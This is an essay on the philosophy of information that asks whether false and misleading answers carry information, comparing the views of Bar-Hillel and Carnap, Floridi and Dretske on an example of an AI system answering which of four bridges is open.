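# Do false and misleading answers carry information?

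## The question, and five answers to test it on

Philosophers of information disagree about whether a false statement can carry information. Some hold that information must be true, so a person who gets a wrong answer to a question has received no information. Others count any meaningful statement as information, whether it is true or false. Yehoshua Bar-Hillel and Rudolf Carnap allowed for false information in their 1952 theory of the information in sentences, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Semantic Conceptions of Information* (2005) describes as the first detailed one. Fred Dretske required information to be true in 1981, because he took it to be what can give a person knowledge.

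### What people mean by "information"

Ordinary English supports both sides. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Information*, most people would accept the inference "If I get the information that p then I know that p", where p stands for any statement. Nobody can know something false, so the inference only works if information is always true. But the same people would see nothing wrong with "Secret services sometimes distribute false information", or with a remark that the witnesses to an accident gave conflicting information. When two witnesses contradict each other, at least one of them has given false information.

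In *The Metaphysics of Information*, Dretske thinks that our use of the word "information" implies truth, given what people want information for. His example is an information booth at a station or airport. A traveller in Vienna asks the way to Kirchberg am Wechsel, and the clerk wrongly tells her that it lies 400 miles due north. She has a legitimate complaint, even though she asked only for information and never specified true information. In Dretske's view, false information is not information, just as a decoy duck is not a duck.

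Michael Dunn answers the booth story with another booth, in a passage that appears in The Informational Turn's blog post *False Information*. People who ask for information expect it to be true, Dunn writes, just as people who walk up to a booth advertising food expect the food to be edible. That expectation isn't part of the meaning of "food", since rotten food is still food. Dunn seems to have the better of this exchange, at least to the extent that the traveller's complaint makes equal sense on either view. She can complain that she got no information or that she got bad information, and the clerk is at fault both ways. Dretske's duck comparison doesn't help his case much, because the two sides disagree about whether false information is like a decoy duck or like rotten food. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry concludes that speakers' intuitions are of little help here. Context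 usually makes clear which sense a speaker has in mind, so people don't need to settle on one in daily life.

A theory does have to settle on one. The truth requirement, which philosophers also call the veridicality thesis, is the claim that nothing false is information. Floridi (2010), in *Semantic information and the correctness theory of truth*, writes that a statement p qualifies as semantic information "only if p is true". On a veridical account of information, meaning one that accepts this requirement, "Rome is the capital of Italy" is information and "Venice is the capital of Italy" is not, although both are good English and anyone can understand them. Both sentences come from The Informational Turn's post *Information and Truth*, which also has a list of walking directions with the left and right turns swapped. Nobody who follows the list will arrive, so it is odd to call it information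 on how to get there.

On a neutral account, a statement can be information whether it is true or false. Scarantino and Piccinini (2010) defend such an account in *Information Without Truth*, arguing that cognitive scientists and computer scientists rely on a notion of information that includes falsehoods.

### The signal, its meaning, its truth and its effect

People who argue about information easily confuse four things: a signal, what it means, whether that meaning is true, and how the signal affects the person who receives it.

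The signal is the physical thing, such as ink, sound or light on a screen. Dretske points out that two speakers can both say "My sister lives in Colorado" and send signals that nobody could tell apart, but mean different things because each is talking about a different woman. The semantic content of a well-formed, meaningful statement is what it says, and false statements have semantic content too.

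Suppose Judith tells a detective that she was at home on the night of the crime. The detective knows what she has said, but not yet whether it is true. On Dretske's view, he therefore does not know whether she has given him any information about her whereabouts. On a neutral account, he already knows that she has given him information, but not yet whether it is correct.

The effect on the hearer can vary independently of all this. In one of Dretske's examples, a clerk gives good directions in German to a traveller who speaks no German. In another, an expert on radioactivity tells a layman the half-life of radium, but the layman doesn't realise he is talking to an expert and doesn't believe him. In both cases, the hearer learns nothing about the subject from a true statement. A false statement can lead a hearer who believes it to travel across a country.

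As Scarantino and Piccinini note, Claude Shannon's 1948 mathematical theory of communication deals with how probable it is that a source selects a given signal, and leaves aside what the signal means. It therefore leaves aside truth as well, so it cannot decide whether a false answer carries information in the sense that the philosophers dispute.

Misinformation is false semantic content, whatever the speaker intended. Disinformation is content that someone puts out in order to mislead. A clerk who misreads the timetable and sends a traveller to the wrong platform gives her misinformation. If he instead sends her there to make her miss the train, he gives her disinformation as well. Søe (2019), however, in *A Floridian dilemma. Semantic information and truth*, distinguishes the two by intention alone and allows either to be true. A misleading answer is an answer, true or false, that tends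 to leave its hearer with a false belief.

### Spots and bells

The word "means" is also ambiguous, in a way that bears directly on the truth requirement. Grice (1957), in *Meaning*, compared the sentence "Those spots mean measles" with a sentence saying that three rings of the bell on a bus mean that the bus is full. Nobody can say that the spots meant measles and then add that the patient did not have measles. But a passenger can say that the three rings mean that the bus is full, and then add that it isn't full and the conductor has made a mistake. Grice called the meaning of the spots natural and the meaning of the bell non-natural.

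He had other ways of telling them apart. We can put what the rings mean in quotation marks ("the bus is full"), but not what the spots mean. We can infer from the rings that the conductor meant something by them, or at least should have, but nobody meant anything by the spots. The remark about measles can fairly be paraphrased as "The fact that he had those spots meant that he had measles." A similar sentence about what the fact of the ringing means would not paraphrase the remark about the bus, even if it is true.

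On Grice's analysis, a person means something non-naturally when he intends to produce some effect in an audience, typically a belief, by getting the audience to recognise that intention. The last condition excludes some cases of deception. If a man leaves someone else's handkerchief near the scene of a murder so that the detective will suspect its owner, the plan may succeed, but neither the handkerchief nor the man's leaving it there means that the owner is the murderer in the way that the rings mean that the bus is full. So a person can plant a false belief in someone without stating anything false, or without stating anything at all.

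Scarantino and Piccinini carry the distinction over from meaning to information. Natural information is what a sign indicates through a reliable connection in the world, as smoke indicates fire. Non-natural information is what a sign says through convention or representation. If a distracted driver rings the bell three times on a nearly empty bus, most people would say that the rings gave false information, and they would be talking about the non-natural kind. (Scarantino and Piccinini part company with Grice over natural signs, since they think smoke can carry natural information about a fire even when there is no fire.)

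An AI system's answer can carry both kinds of information. By the conventions of English, the sentence "The bridge is open" means the same thing even when the bridge is shut. But if a system nearly always produces that sentence when the bridge is open and hardly ever when it is shut, its appearance is also a natural sign that the bridge is open, just as the needle of a working fuel gauge is a sign of how much fuel is in the tank. People who disagree about whether a wrong answer "carries information" may well have different kinds in mind.

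### Probabilities before and after an answer

To measure how an answer changes its hearer's beliefs, we need to describe those beliefs before and after she hears it. The usual way is to use probabilities. Her prior probability for a possibility is the probability she gives it before the answer, and her posterior probability is the probability she gives it afterwards.

In a simple case from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic and Information*, a waiter brings a soda and an espresso to two customers. Before anyone speaks, he might give each way of setting down the drinks a probability of 1/2. When one customer says she ordered the soda, he rules out the arrangement that doesn't fit, and the probability of the other arrangement rises to 1. If she has misremembered her order, his probabilities change in the same way, and he gives both customers the wrong drinks.

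Most answers leave some doubt. Suppose a driver knows that exactly one of four bridges, A to D, is open, and gives each a prior probability of 1/4. She thinks that a system names the open bridge 70 per cent of the time and each of the other three 10 per cent of the time. She asks it which bridge is open, and it answers "C is open". For each bridge, she multiplies the prior by the probability of getting this answer if that bridge were open. The product is 1/4 × 0.7 = 0.175 for C and 1/4 × 0.1 = 0.025 for each of the others. The four products add up to 0.25, which was her probability of getting this answer before she asked. Dividing each product by that total gives posteriors of 0.7 for C and 0.1 for each of A, B and D.

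She never needed to know which bridge was actually open. Priors and posteriors describe the hearer's beliefs, so a hearer can calculate correctly and still end up further from the truth than she began.

### Four bridges and five answers

The same bridges will do as a test case, with the facts filled in. Exactly one of the four is open, and it is B. The driver knows that one is open but not which, gives each a probability of 1/4, and asks an AI system which it is. Here are five answers that she might get:

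- (T) "B is open."
- (F) "A is open."
- (V) "A, B or C is open."
- (X) "A is open and A is not open."
- (M) "The toll booth at A is staffed today."

T and F differ by a single letter, and the driver initially thinks them equally likely. If an account of information treats them differently, it must be because of which bridges are actually open. V is true because B is among the bridges it lists, but it rules out only D. X is a contradiction, so no arrangement of open and closed bridges would make it true. It looks artificial, but contradictions have caused serious problems for one of the main accounts.

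M is also true. There are staff in the booth at A today to turn cars back, but the driver does not know why they are there. She may reason that nobody staffs a toll booth on a closed bridge, and head for A. She would then end up at the same closed bridge as if she had been told F, even though M does not state which bridge is open. M is a little like the handkerchief, except that M makes a statement, which is correct.

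### Why the choice of account matters for AI

Søe argues that the whole dispute over truth is verbal. She uses the philosopher David Chalmers's method of banning the disputed word and seeing whether any disagreement is left. True semantic content becomes "information1", and semantic content in general becomes "information2". Luciano Floridi, who defends the truth requirement, and Don Fallis, who rejects it, can agree that both exist and that everything in information1 is also in information2. They disagree about which one should be called "information". Likewise, they could agree that F is false, that the driver understood it and that she drove to A, and still disagree about whether she had received information.

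The philosophical dispute does seem to be verbal. But Chalmers himself allows that the outcome of a verbal dispute can matter, and this one matters as soon as anyone bases a measure on the word "information".

An AI system that only answers questions may still redirect a good deal of traffic if thousands of drivers follow its answers. Measuring this effect requires an influence measure, a number for how far an answer changes what its hearer believes or does. The problem is older than AI. In 1949, Warren Weaver distinguished the technical problems that Shannon's theory deals with from semantic problems about meaning and truth, and both from what he called "influential" problems, about the effect of information on human behaviour.

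If we measure a system's influence by how much information it gives people, the result depends on what counts as information. If only truths count, the measure excludes by definition any influence that false answers have. If falsehoods count too, we can't tell from a large number whether the drivers were helped or misled. An earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Semantic Conceptions of Information* says that the worst that can happen to someone who asks a question is to get no answer or a wrong one, "which will leave you with zero new information". But these outcomes differ for a driver, who still gives each bridge a probability of 1/4 if she gets no answer but heads for a closed one if she believes a wrong answer.

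## Bar-Hillel and Carnap: why a contradiction scores highest

In *An Outline of a Theory of Semantic Information* (1952), Carnap and Bar-Hillel score a statement by how many possibilities it rules out. Giving no answer rules out nothing, so it scores zero. The wrong answer F ("A is open") and the right answer T ("B is open") each rule out three of the four bridges, so they score the same. The contradiction X ("A is open and A is not open") rules out every possibility, so it scores highest. Floridi treats the contradiction's score as a reason to think that only truths are information.

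### A language with 64 possible states

Carnap and Bar-Hillel use a simple language with names for a finite number of individuals, a finite number of predicates that each apply to a single individual (such as "male"), and the connectives "not", "and", "or", "if" and "if and only if". Their running example is a census of a community with three inhabitants, a, b and c. It records only whether each inhabitant is male or female, and young or old. That makes six yes-or-no questions, so there are 2⁶ = 64 possible outcomes. A state description is a sentence that gives one of these outcomes in full, for example that a is a young man, b a young woman and c an old woman.

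The sentence "a is male and young, and b is female and young" is true in four of the 64 states, because it leaves open only c's sex and age. Carnap and Bar-Hillel identify the content of a sentence with the states it excludes, here the other 60. (Strictly, the content is the set of negations of those 60 state descriptions, and the sentence implies every negation in the set.) A state description excludes 63 states, and no sentence can exclude more without contradicting itself. A tautology, such as "a is male or a is not male", is true in every state and excludes none.

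Carnap and Bar-Hillel turn content into an amount by giving each state a positive weight, with the weights adding up to 1. The prior probability of a sentence s, written p(s), is the total weight of the states in which s is true. If all 64 states get the same weight, which is the simplest choice, "a and b are both male" has a probability of 1/4. But Carnap and Bar-Hillel think equal weights are unsuitable for ordinary science, because with them no number of observed men would make it more likely that the next person is a man. They also work out a weighting that favours communities whose members are alike, which gives the same sentence a probability of 0.3. The scores therefore depend to some extent on the weights, but the score of a contradiction doesn't, because a contradiction is true in no state and so has a probability of zero on any weighting.

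### Why there are two measures

Carnap and Bar-Hillel define two measures of the amount of information in a sentence:

cont(s) = 1 − p(s)

inf(s) = log₂(1/p(s))

The content measure, cont, is the total weight of the states that a sentence excludes, and runs from 0 to 1. The other measure, inf, is in bits. A sentence with a probability of 1/2 gets one bit, one with a probability of 1/4 gets two, and each further halving adds one more. The formula for inf has the same form as Shannon's measure, but Shannon's probabilities are the frequencies of signals, while Carnap and Bar-Hillel's come from the weights on the states.

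They need two measures because people expect incompatible things of "amount of information". Suppose we hear that a is male, and then that b is young. Each sentence has a cont of 1/2, but together they have a cont of only 3/4, so the second adds 1/4. The total falls short of 1 because both sentences imply "a is male or b is young", which has a cont of 1/4 that we must count only once. A third unrelated fact of the same kind would add 1/8. But b's being young is just as surprising after we have heard about a as it was before, so it seems it should add just as much. By inf it does, since each fact adds one bit however many came before it.

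However, inf behaves strangely in other cases, where two sentences together are worth more than the sum of their separate values. For example, the answers "A, B or C is open" and "B, C or D is open" each rule out one bridge and get 0.415 bits, but together they rule out two bridges and get a full bit. Carnap and Bar-Hillel give a more extreme example, in which a thing belongs to one of 64 equally probable kinds. One sentence narrows these down to 32 kinds and another to a different 32, with only one kind in common. Each sentence is worth one bit, but together they identify the kind exactly and are worth six. Under cont, two sentences together are never worth more than the sum of their separate values.

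So cont is additive when two sentences have no content in common, and inf is additive when neither sentence affects the probability of the other. Carnap and Bar-Hillel conclude that there are at least two notions of amount of information, and that no single measure will satisfy all our intuitions.

### Scoring the five answers

For the bridges, we use four states, one for each bridge that might be the open one, and give each a weight of 1/4. The five answers score as follows.

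| Answer | Bridges it leaves possible | Probability | cont | inf (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T: "B is open." | B | 1/4 | 0.75 | 2 |
| F: "A is open." | A | 1/4 | 0.75 | 2 |
| V: "A, B or C is open." | A, B, C | 3/4 | 0.25 | 0.415 |
| X: "A is open and A is not open." | none | 0 | 1 | infinite |
| M: "The toll booth at A is staffed today." | A, B, C, D | 1 | 0 | 0 |

(In the census, "a is male or b is young" has the same probability as V. Carnap and Bar-Hillel print its inf as 0.412, a small slip for 0.415.)

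T and F get the same scores because the calculation doesn't depend on which bridge is open. V is true but scores much lower than F because it is vaguer.

M gets zero because it excludes no state of the bridges. In a larger language, with a predicate for staffed booths, it would have some content, but that content would still be about booths. The theory doesn't count the driver's inference that a staffed booth must mean an open bridge. Carnap and Bar-Hillel deliberately leave out what a speaker intends to convey and what a hearer gets from a message. They suggest thinking of their scores as the information a message would carry for an "ideal" receiver, who forgets nothing and knows all of logic and mathematics. Such a receiver would get no information from "17 × 19 = 323". They accept that an ordinary person might get a good deal from it, in a psychological sense of "information" that they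 don't try to measure.

The scores also depend on what we treat as already known. We could have started with all 16 patterns of open and closed bridges and then added the driver's knowledge that exactly one is open. T would then still add 2 bits by inf, but only 3/16 by cont, instead of 3/4. What an answer adds by inf depends only on how probable the driver thought it was, but what it adds by cont also shrinks as she knows more beforehand.

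X excludes all four states, so its cont is 1. Its inf is infinite because 1/p grows without limit as p approaches zero. Suppose a driver hears that D is closed, then that C is closed, then that A is closed. Each message adds 0.25 to cont, and the three messages add 0.415, 0.585 and 1 bit in turn to inf. She now knows that B is open. If she then hears that B is closed too, that adds another 0.25 to cont and infinitely many bits to inf. These four steps are the same as the last four in a table where Carnap and Bar-Hillel rule out the 64 states of their census one by one.

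None of the four messages contradicts itself, and they might well come from four different people. The same result appears whenever a driver gets an answer that contradicts an earlier one. If she hears T from one system and then F from another, F adds an infinite number of bits to what she already had.

### "Too informative to be true"

Carnap and Bar-Hillel note this result in their report well before they introduce probabilities. They require that the information in one sentence include the information in another if and only if the first implies the second. In classical logic, a contradiction implies every sentence, so its information must include the information in every other sentence.

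Bar-Hillel and Carnap admit that giving a contradiction the highest score may seem strange, since no ideal receiver would accept one. But they don't mean "information" to imply truth. A false sentence that asserts a lot is highly informative in their sense, and a contradiction asserts so much that it is "too informative to be true".

This seems a perfectly good defence of a measure of how much a sentence excludes, since nothing can exclude more than a sentence that excludes everything. It is much less convincing as an account of how much a hearer learns. F at least gives the driver somewhere to go. X gives her no reason to prefer any bridge to another, and if she tries to calculate posterior probabilities by keeping only the states in which X is true, she has no states left and has to divide by zero. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy doubts that the defence has satisfied many people.

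Floridi named this result the Bar-Hillel–Carnap paradox in *Outline of a Theory of Strongly Semantic Information* (2004), though he admitted that "paradox" was a slight exaggeration. He objected that Bar-Hillel and Carnap's theory assigns more content to "A triangle has four sides" than to the true statement that the earth has only one moon. According to de Medeiros, in *Floridi's Semantic Information Revisited* (2026), the paradox is still one of the main motives for Floridi's own theory.

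We can set it out as an argument:

1. The less probable a statement is, the more information it carries.
2. A contradiction has a probability of zero.
3. All information is informative, and more information is more informative.
4. Therefore, a contradiction is the most informative statement there is.

### Giving contradictions a special score

The inverse relation between information and probability is hard to give up for ordinary statements. The philosopher Lundgren points out that "We have a meeting next Wednesday at 7 p.m." is less probable than "We have a meeting next week", and more informative, because it excludes more alternatives. Giving up the relation also wouldn't stop contradictions from ranking as most informative, since Carnap and Bar-Hillel can derive that ranking from implication alone.

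A more modest proposal is to keep the relation for statements that could be true and treat impossible ones separately. Floridi lists three ways of doing this. Lozinskii gives every inconsistent case the same infinite value, by analogy with economics, where an impossible thing has an infinite price. Jeffrey, in decision theory, excludes impossible outcomes in advance. Mingers, as well as Aisbett and Gibbon, give inconsistent cases a value of zero.

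Giving contradictions an infinite value doesn't help, since inf already does that. Leaving out impossible cases works well in Shannon's theory, which divides the total probability among the signals that can occur. But people do utter contradictions, so a theory of sentences should have some way of dealing with them.

Zero fits the driver's situation best, although it conflicts with the rule that a statement carries at least as much information as anything it implies. "B is open and A is open" implies T, but it is inconsistent given that only one bridge is open, so it would get zero while T alone gets 2 bits. This conflict does not seem serious, because a driver who hears that both bridges are open is worse off than one who hears only T. Anyone who wants to keep the rule can limit it to consistent statements.

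Negro and Pistoia-Reda give a principled version of this repair in *The contradiction puzzle for logicality* (2025). They propose that a sentence is informative only if it is true in at least one possible world, and that how informative it is then depends on how many alternatives it excludes. Their proposal responds to a puzzle in linguistics. Some linguists hold that speakers reject "Some students but John smoke" because, on the standard analysis, it is a contradiction and therefore uninformative. But linguists in the same tradition also hold that speakers favour readings that are true in fewer situations, because such readings are more informative. They use this to explain why we usually take "John ate pasta or broccoli" to mean that he didn't eat both. By that standard, a contradiction would be the most informative reading of all. Negro and Pistoia-Reda can keep both ideas because they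 require an informative sentence to be possibly true.

They also observe that people respond to a tautology with "Obviously!" but to a contradiction with "What?!" The hearer of a contradiction then looks for another meaning, such as that it is raining but not very much. They predict that speakers will reject ungrammatical contradictions more strongly than ungrammatical tautologies, but they have not yet tested this.

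A stricter requirement is that an informative statement be contingent, meaning true in some possible states and false in others. The rationale is that we can learn how things are from a statement only if things could have been otherwise. This excludes tautologies as well as contradictions, which changes little for tautologies because they already scored zero. F passes this test too, because A could have been the open bridge.

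### Could a contradiction be true?

Floridi goes further than these repairs by requiring information to be true and also measuring how closely a statement fits the actual situation. If no contradiction is true, no contradiction is information, and the paradox cannot arise.

Allo (2010), in *A classical prejudice?*, argues that requiring information to be true excludes contradictions only if we assume that contradictions are never true. Philosophers known as dialetheists believe that some contradictions are true as well as false, and these would meet the requirement. To exclude them, Floridi would need to add that information cannot be false, which Allo calls the non-falsity thesis. In classical logic, the two requirements are equivalent because no statement is both true and false.

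Someone could also use a non-classical logic to deny that a contradiction has a probability of zero. The Informational Turn's *Paraconsistent Semantic Information* raises the question of whether the paradox would survive a switch to LP, the "logic of paradox". LP allows for states in which bridge A is both open and not open. X would be true in those states, so it would no longer exclude everything and could have an ordinary score. This may appeal to people who already have other reasons to believe in true contradictions, but for everyone else, they are a lot to accept just to fix a scoring problem.

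### Being information and being informative

The remaining assumption is that all information is informative. Lundgren thinks the argument goes wrong here, and notes that Carnap and Bar-Hillel made the same assumption as Floridi. In Lundgren's view, whether a statement is information doesn't depend on the state of the world, but how informative it is arguably does. A witness who lies in court has given the jury information, though someone who relied on it and later discovered the lie could fairly complain that it wasn't informative. Newton's mechanics is also information even though it is strictly false, and how informative it is depends on what someone wants to use it for.

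On this view, X is information because it is meaningful and well formed, but it need not inform anyone of anything. Lundgren points out that Floridi once describes tautologies as information without informativeness, although elsewhere Floridi holds that anything that lacks informative content is not information.

Fresco and Michael (2016), in *Information and Veridicality*, give a similar diagnosis. They argue that the result seems paradoxical only to someone who assumes that "information" and "informativeness" are synonyms, that logic is a theory of inference, or that validity is enough to make an inference rational, and they reject all three assumptions. The two about logic matter because every statement follows validly from a contradiction. If people ought to infer whatever follows validly, a driver who hears X could infer that B is open, that C is open, and anything else she liked, and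 X would seem to be a very rich source of information. But a conclusion can follow from X without the driver having a good reason to believe it. A sensible driver would conclude that something had gone wrong with the system and ask again.

This diagnosis seems correct, and it removes the appearance of paradox without requiring information to be true, but it doesn't provide a new score. Lundgren acknowledges that Carnap and Bar-Hillel's formulas would still need repair before they could measure informativeness, and suggests that Floridi's measure might work. Lundgren also keeps informativeness connected to truth, and for that purpose retains true information as a narrower concept within information. So F counts as information on this account, but may not be informative at all, even though it can send a driver to the wrong bridge. Anyone who wants a score must still settle how informativeness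 depends on truth.

### Consistency is enough

Requiring that an informative statement could be true is enough to stop X from getting the highest score. T, F and V all meet this requirement and keep their scores. The truth requirement also excludes X, at least in classical logic, but it excludes F as well. The paradox gives no reason to exclude F, whose score of 2 bits is not absurd in the way that X's infinite score is. F picks out one bridge from four, exactly as T does. There may be other good reasons to say that F carries no information.

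Consistency is also much easier to check than truth. We can see that X is impossible just by reading it, but to find out that F is false, somebody has to look at the bridges. As Floridi mentions, databases already have to be consistent to preserve the integrity of their data.

The truth requirement also leads to a paradox. Lundgren's example is the sentence "This is not semantic information". Suppose that it meets every condition for being information except, perhaps, truth. If it is true, then on a veridical account it is information, which contradicts what it says. If it is false, then it isn't information, so it is true. On a neutral account, the sentence is information because it is meaningful, and it is simply false. Macaulay Ferguson (2015), in *Two paradoxes of semantic information*, likewise constructs a pair of statements that Carnap and Bar-Hillel's theory can handle consistently,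 but that a family of rival theories must treat as both conveying and not conveying information. Lundgren doesn't claim to have refuted the truth requirement. Its defenders could, for example, restrict the language to exclude such sentences, but they would then also have to exclude many ordinary sentences about what is true and what is information.

A consistency requirement has to cover sets of answers as well as single ones. If one system answers T and another answers F, each answer is consistent on its own, and only the two combined get the infinite score. Without leaving her car, the driver can work out that at least one system is wrong, but not which one.

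## Dretske: information is what can give knowledge

Nobody can learn from F ("A is open") that bridge A is open, because A is shut. Dretske's (1983) *Précis of Knowledge and the Flow of Information*, which summarizes his 1981 book, builds a theory on this kind of observation. In his view, information is what a person needs in order to know something, and a falsehood can't supply it. On this theory, many true answers don't carry information either.

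### The definition

The definition uses three letters: r for the signal, s for the thing it is about, and k for what the receiver already knows about the possibilities. The signal r carries the information that s is F if and only if

P(s is F | r and k) = 1, and

P(s is F | k) < 1,

where the vertical bar means "given". For example, the reading on a fuel gauge carries the information that there is some fuel left only if the probability of there being fuel, given that reading, is 1. The second line excludes what the receiver knew anyway. If a driver already knows that B is open, no answer can carry that information for her.

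The first line implies that information must be true. If the tank could be empty with the needle where it is, the probability of fuel would be less than 1. So if the reading carries the information that there is fuel, there is fuel. (With infinitely many possibilities, an event of probability 1 can fail to happen, but that problem doesn't arise with four bridges.) On a day when bridge A is shut, no signal can carry the information that A is open, however much the driver trusts it.

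Dretske means objective probabilities, not the driver's own. They depend on lawful connections between the signal and its source. His thermometer carries the information that his room is at 72°F, because it would not read 72 unless the room were at that temperature. It doesn't carry the same information about another room that happens to be equally warm.

So information in this sense is what the first section called natural information. The meaning of a sentence doesn't determine what information an utterance of it carries. When Herman says he won't come to a party, his statement may carry the information that he speaks English, although it doesn't mean that.

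The information a receiver gets can also depend heavily on what she already knows. Suppose a chess player learns that her opponent's knight is not on a certain square. If she already knows that it could only have gone there or to one other square, she also gets the information that it is on the other one. A player who doesn't know this gets only the information that the knight is not on the first square.

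### The argument from knowledge

Dretske, in *Epistemology and Information*, defends the truth requirement by way of knowledge. His argument comes down to this:

1. The information that p can give a person the knowledge that p.
2. Nobody can know that p unless p is true.
3. Therefore, nothing is the information that p unless p is true.

Hardly anyone disputes that knowledge requires truth, but the claim that information can give knowledge is more open to question. Dretske supports it with examples of what people ordinarily call information, such as what teachers dispense, what train schedules contain and what spies ferret out. These examples suggest that people need information to know things, but the argument requires the converse, that all information can give knowledge. Suppose that a timetable lists forty trains, one with the wrong departure time. On a neutral account, it contains forty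 pieces of information, thirty-nine of which can give a traveller knowledge. Dretske's examples don't rule this out.

The claim also excludes statements that are true only by luck. In one of Dretske's cases, eight employees draw lots for an unpleasant task, Herman loses, and they send their employer a memo with his name on it. The messenger loses the memo, can't remember the name, and writes down one of the eight at random. By chance he writes "Herman". The new memo is true, but the employer can't learn from it who has to do the task, since the probability that it is Herman is still 1/8. If information must be able to give knowledge, this memo doesn't carry the information that Herman lost. Dretske accepts that result, but anyone who wants to exclude only false statements needs a different argument.

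In his 1983 summary, Dretske also relies on the comparison with decoy ducks, which Floridi uses too. He adds that dictionaries relate information to intelligence, news, instruction and knowledge, and that all of these have an important connection to truth. Knowledge certainly does, but the others help his case less, since intelligence can be faulty and news can be wrong.

Dretske admits that not everyone uses the word "information" as he does. In computing, almost anything you can enter into a database counts as information, and a computer will store and retrieve "Paris is the capital of Italy" in the same way as "Paris is the capital of France". He allows that for some purposes people may ignore the difference between truth and falsity, and perhaps even should, but he insists that nobody can build a science of knowledge that way. This concession is significant because it makes the truth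 requirement depend on what we want a theory of information for.

### Why the probability has to be 1

A threshold of 0.9, say, might seem more realistic. Dretske argues that any threshold below 1 would have consequences that he can't accept.

One problem with a threshold below 1 is that a report could carry two pieces of information separately without carrying them together. Suppose the threshold is 0.9, and a report makes it 0.91 probable that A is shut and 0.91 probable that C is shut. The report would carry both pieces of information. But since exactly one bridge is open, the probability that it is A or C is 0.09 + 0.09 = 0.18. The probability that both are shut is therefore only 0.82, so the report would not carry the information that both are shut.

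Another problem arises when people pass messages on. Dretske accepts the xerox principle, which says that if C carries the information that B, and B carries the information that A, then C carries the information that A. Similarly, a perfect copy of a perfect copy should lose nothing. Suppose each link in a chain is right with a probability of 0.91, independently of the others. The chance that every link is right is 0.83 for two links and only 0.39 for ten. Each link would meet the threshold but the chain as a whole would not, so the xerox principle would fail.

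His remaining reason is about knowledge. Suppose someone draws a ball at random from a bag with 94 red balls and 6 white ones. We can't know from the contents of the bag alone that the ball is red, so Dretske sees no reason to say that we have the information that it is. A higher probability threshold wouldn't help. In a fair lottery with a million tickets, each ticket has a probability of 0.999999 of losing, but a ticket holder still can't know before the draw that hers will lose.

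### Channel conditions

An obvious objection is that hardly anything has a probability of exactly 1. The spring in a gauge might break, or a prankster might interfere with the needle. Dretske replies that people always work out probabilities against a background they treat as fixed, which he calls the channel conditions. If a gauge is in good order, its unbroken spring is part of that background, so a break gets a probability of zero. He compares this to calling a pocket empty without counting the dust and air molecules in it.

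Dretske concedes that there is something arbitrary, or at least practical, about what we treat as fixed. His example of a meter shows how much this matters. The meter measures some quantity Q and is perfectly reliable below 100 but erratic above, and its users don't know this. One of them reads "84" and believes it. If we consider only that reading, the meter carries the information that Q is 84, because it would not read 84 otherwise. But she would have believed "104" just as readily, so we might consider all the readings she would trust, and then the channel is unreliable. In 1981, Dretske favoured judging each signal separately. He later described this as a choice, and said that such choices could be expressed in communication theory but not derived from it.

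An AI system might similarly be perfectly reliable about bridges and very unreliable about ferries. If a driver trusts it on both, whether its answers about bridges carry information for the driver depends on whether we count only those answers or its answers about ferries too.

Jäger (2004), in *Skepticism, Information, and Closure*, raises a further difficulty. If one statement implies another, the implied statement is at least as probable, so whenever the first has a probability of 1, the second does too. "B is open" implies that nobody has faked the data to make B look open when it is shut. An answer that carried the information that B is open would therefore also seem to carry the information that nobody has done this, which no driver could learn just by asking the system. Dretske denies that signals can rule out such far-fetched possibilities.

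Dretske seems to have a way out. If the channel conditions already exclude faked data, the probability that nobody faked the data is 1 before the answer arrives, so by the second line of the definition the answer doesn't carry that information. Jäger responds that Dretske takes such sceptical possibilities seriously, which means giving them some probability. But if faking still has some probability after the answer arrives, the answer didn't make it certain that B was open. Dretske can avoid the result as long as he uses the same channel conditions for both lines, though the driver then has to take for granted that nobody faked the data, which she hasn't checked.

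### The 85 per cent system and the stopped clock

Suppose that one of four bridges is open, and each is equally likely to be the open one. An AI system names the open bridge 85 per cent of the time and each of the others 5 per cent of the time. These errors are part of how the system works, so we can't rule them out. Today B is open, but the system gives the false answer F, that A is open. Given F, the probability that A is open is 0.85, so F doesn't carry the information that A is open, and it couldn't anyway, because A is shut.

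Suppose instead that it gives the true answer T ("B is open"). The probability that B is open is then 0.85, so T doesn't carry the information that B is open. Neither answer even carries the information that some particular bridge is shut, since each leaves every bridge with at least a 0.05 probability of being open. So on Dretske's definition, neither T nor F carries any information about which bridge is open.

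This result is surprising because the system scores fairly well by the standards of communication theory. The formula that Dretske takes from the theory starts with the information that the source generates and subtracts the average uncertainty that remains after a message. Here the source generates 2 bits and 0.85 bits of uncertainty remain (the resemblance to the system's accuracy is a coincidence), so the system transmits 1.15 bits per answer on average. A driver who follows it will reach the open bridge far more often than one who guesses. But Dretske's definition concerns the information *that* something is so, and a high average doesn't make any single answer certain.

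The Informational Turn's *Some Offhand Commentary on Fred Dretske’s Knowledge and the Flow of Information* gives a clearer example of why Dretske wants to exclude some truths. A clock's battery dies at 6.30 p.m., and someone happens to look at it at 6.30 p.m. the next day. The clock shows the right time, but it would have shown 6.30 whenever she looked. If every minute of the day is equally likely, the probability that it is 6.30 p.m. is still 1 in 1,440 after she looks, so the clock doesn't carry the information that it is 6.30.

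She seems to learn nothing from the clock. Treating T the same way seems less right, since T raises the probability that B is open from 0.25 to 0.85 and the clock doesn't raise any probability. Dretske's definition has no middle category for answers that are good evidence but don't give certainty.

Under this definition, a false answer can also carry information. Suppose that a different system names the open bridge correctly every time, except that it answers "A is open" when B is the open one. Today B is open, so it gives F. Given F, the probability that A or B is open is 1, whereas before the answer it was 1/2. So F carries the information that A or B is open, although F is false. Most drivers will believe F and go to A, but for a driver who already knows that A is shut, F carries the information that B is open. Dretske's truth requirement therefore applies to the information that an answer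 carries, not to the answer itself.

### Imperfect detectors

In *Probability and information*, Suppes thinks that Dretske's insistence on probability 1 suits an idealised world rather than the real one. When a lawyer is on holiday, his office may have information about his travel plans without knowing exactly where he is. An estate agent's information about houses for sale is also partial, which surprises nobody. Physicists expect any particle counter to give some false alarms and miss some particles, but it would be absurd to say that their experiments convey no information.

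Suppes also directly answers two of the arguments for probability 1. He sees nothing wrong with a conclusion being less certain than each piece of evidence it depends on, since that is an ordinary fact about probability. And when people pass messages on, the information does decay, as everyone expects. Engineers and scientists plan for such errors, and Suppes thinks Dretske should too.

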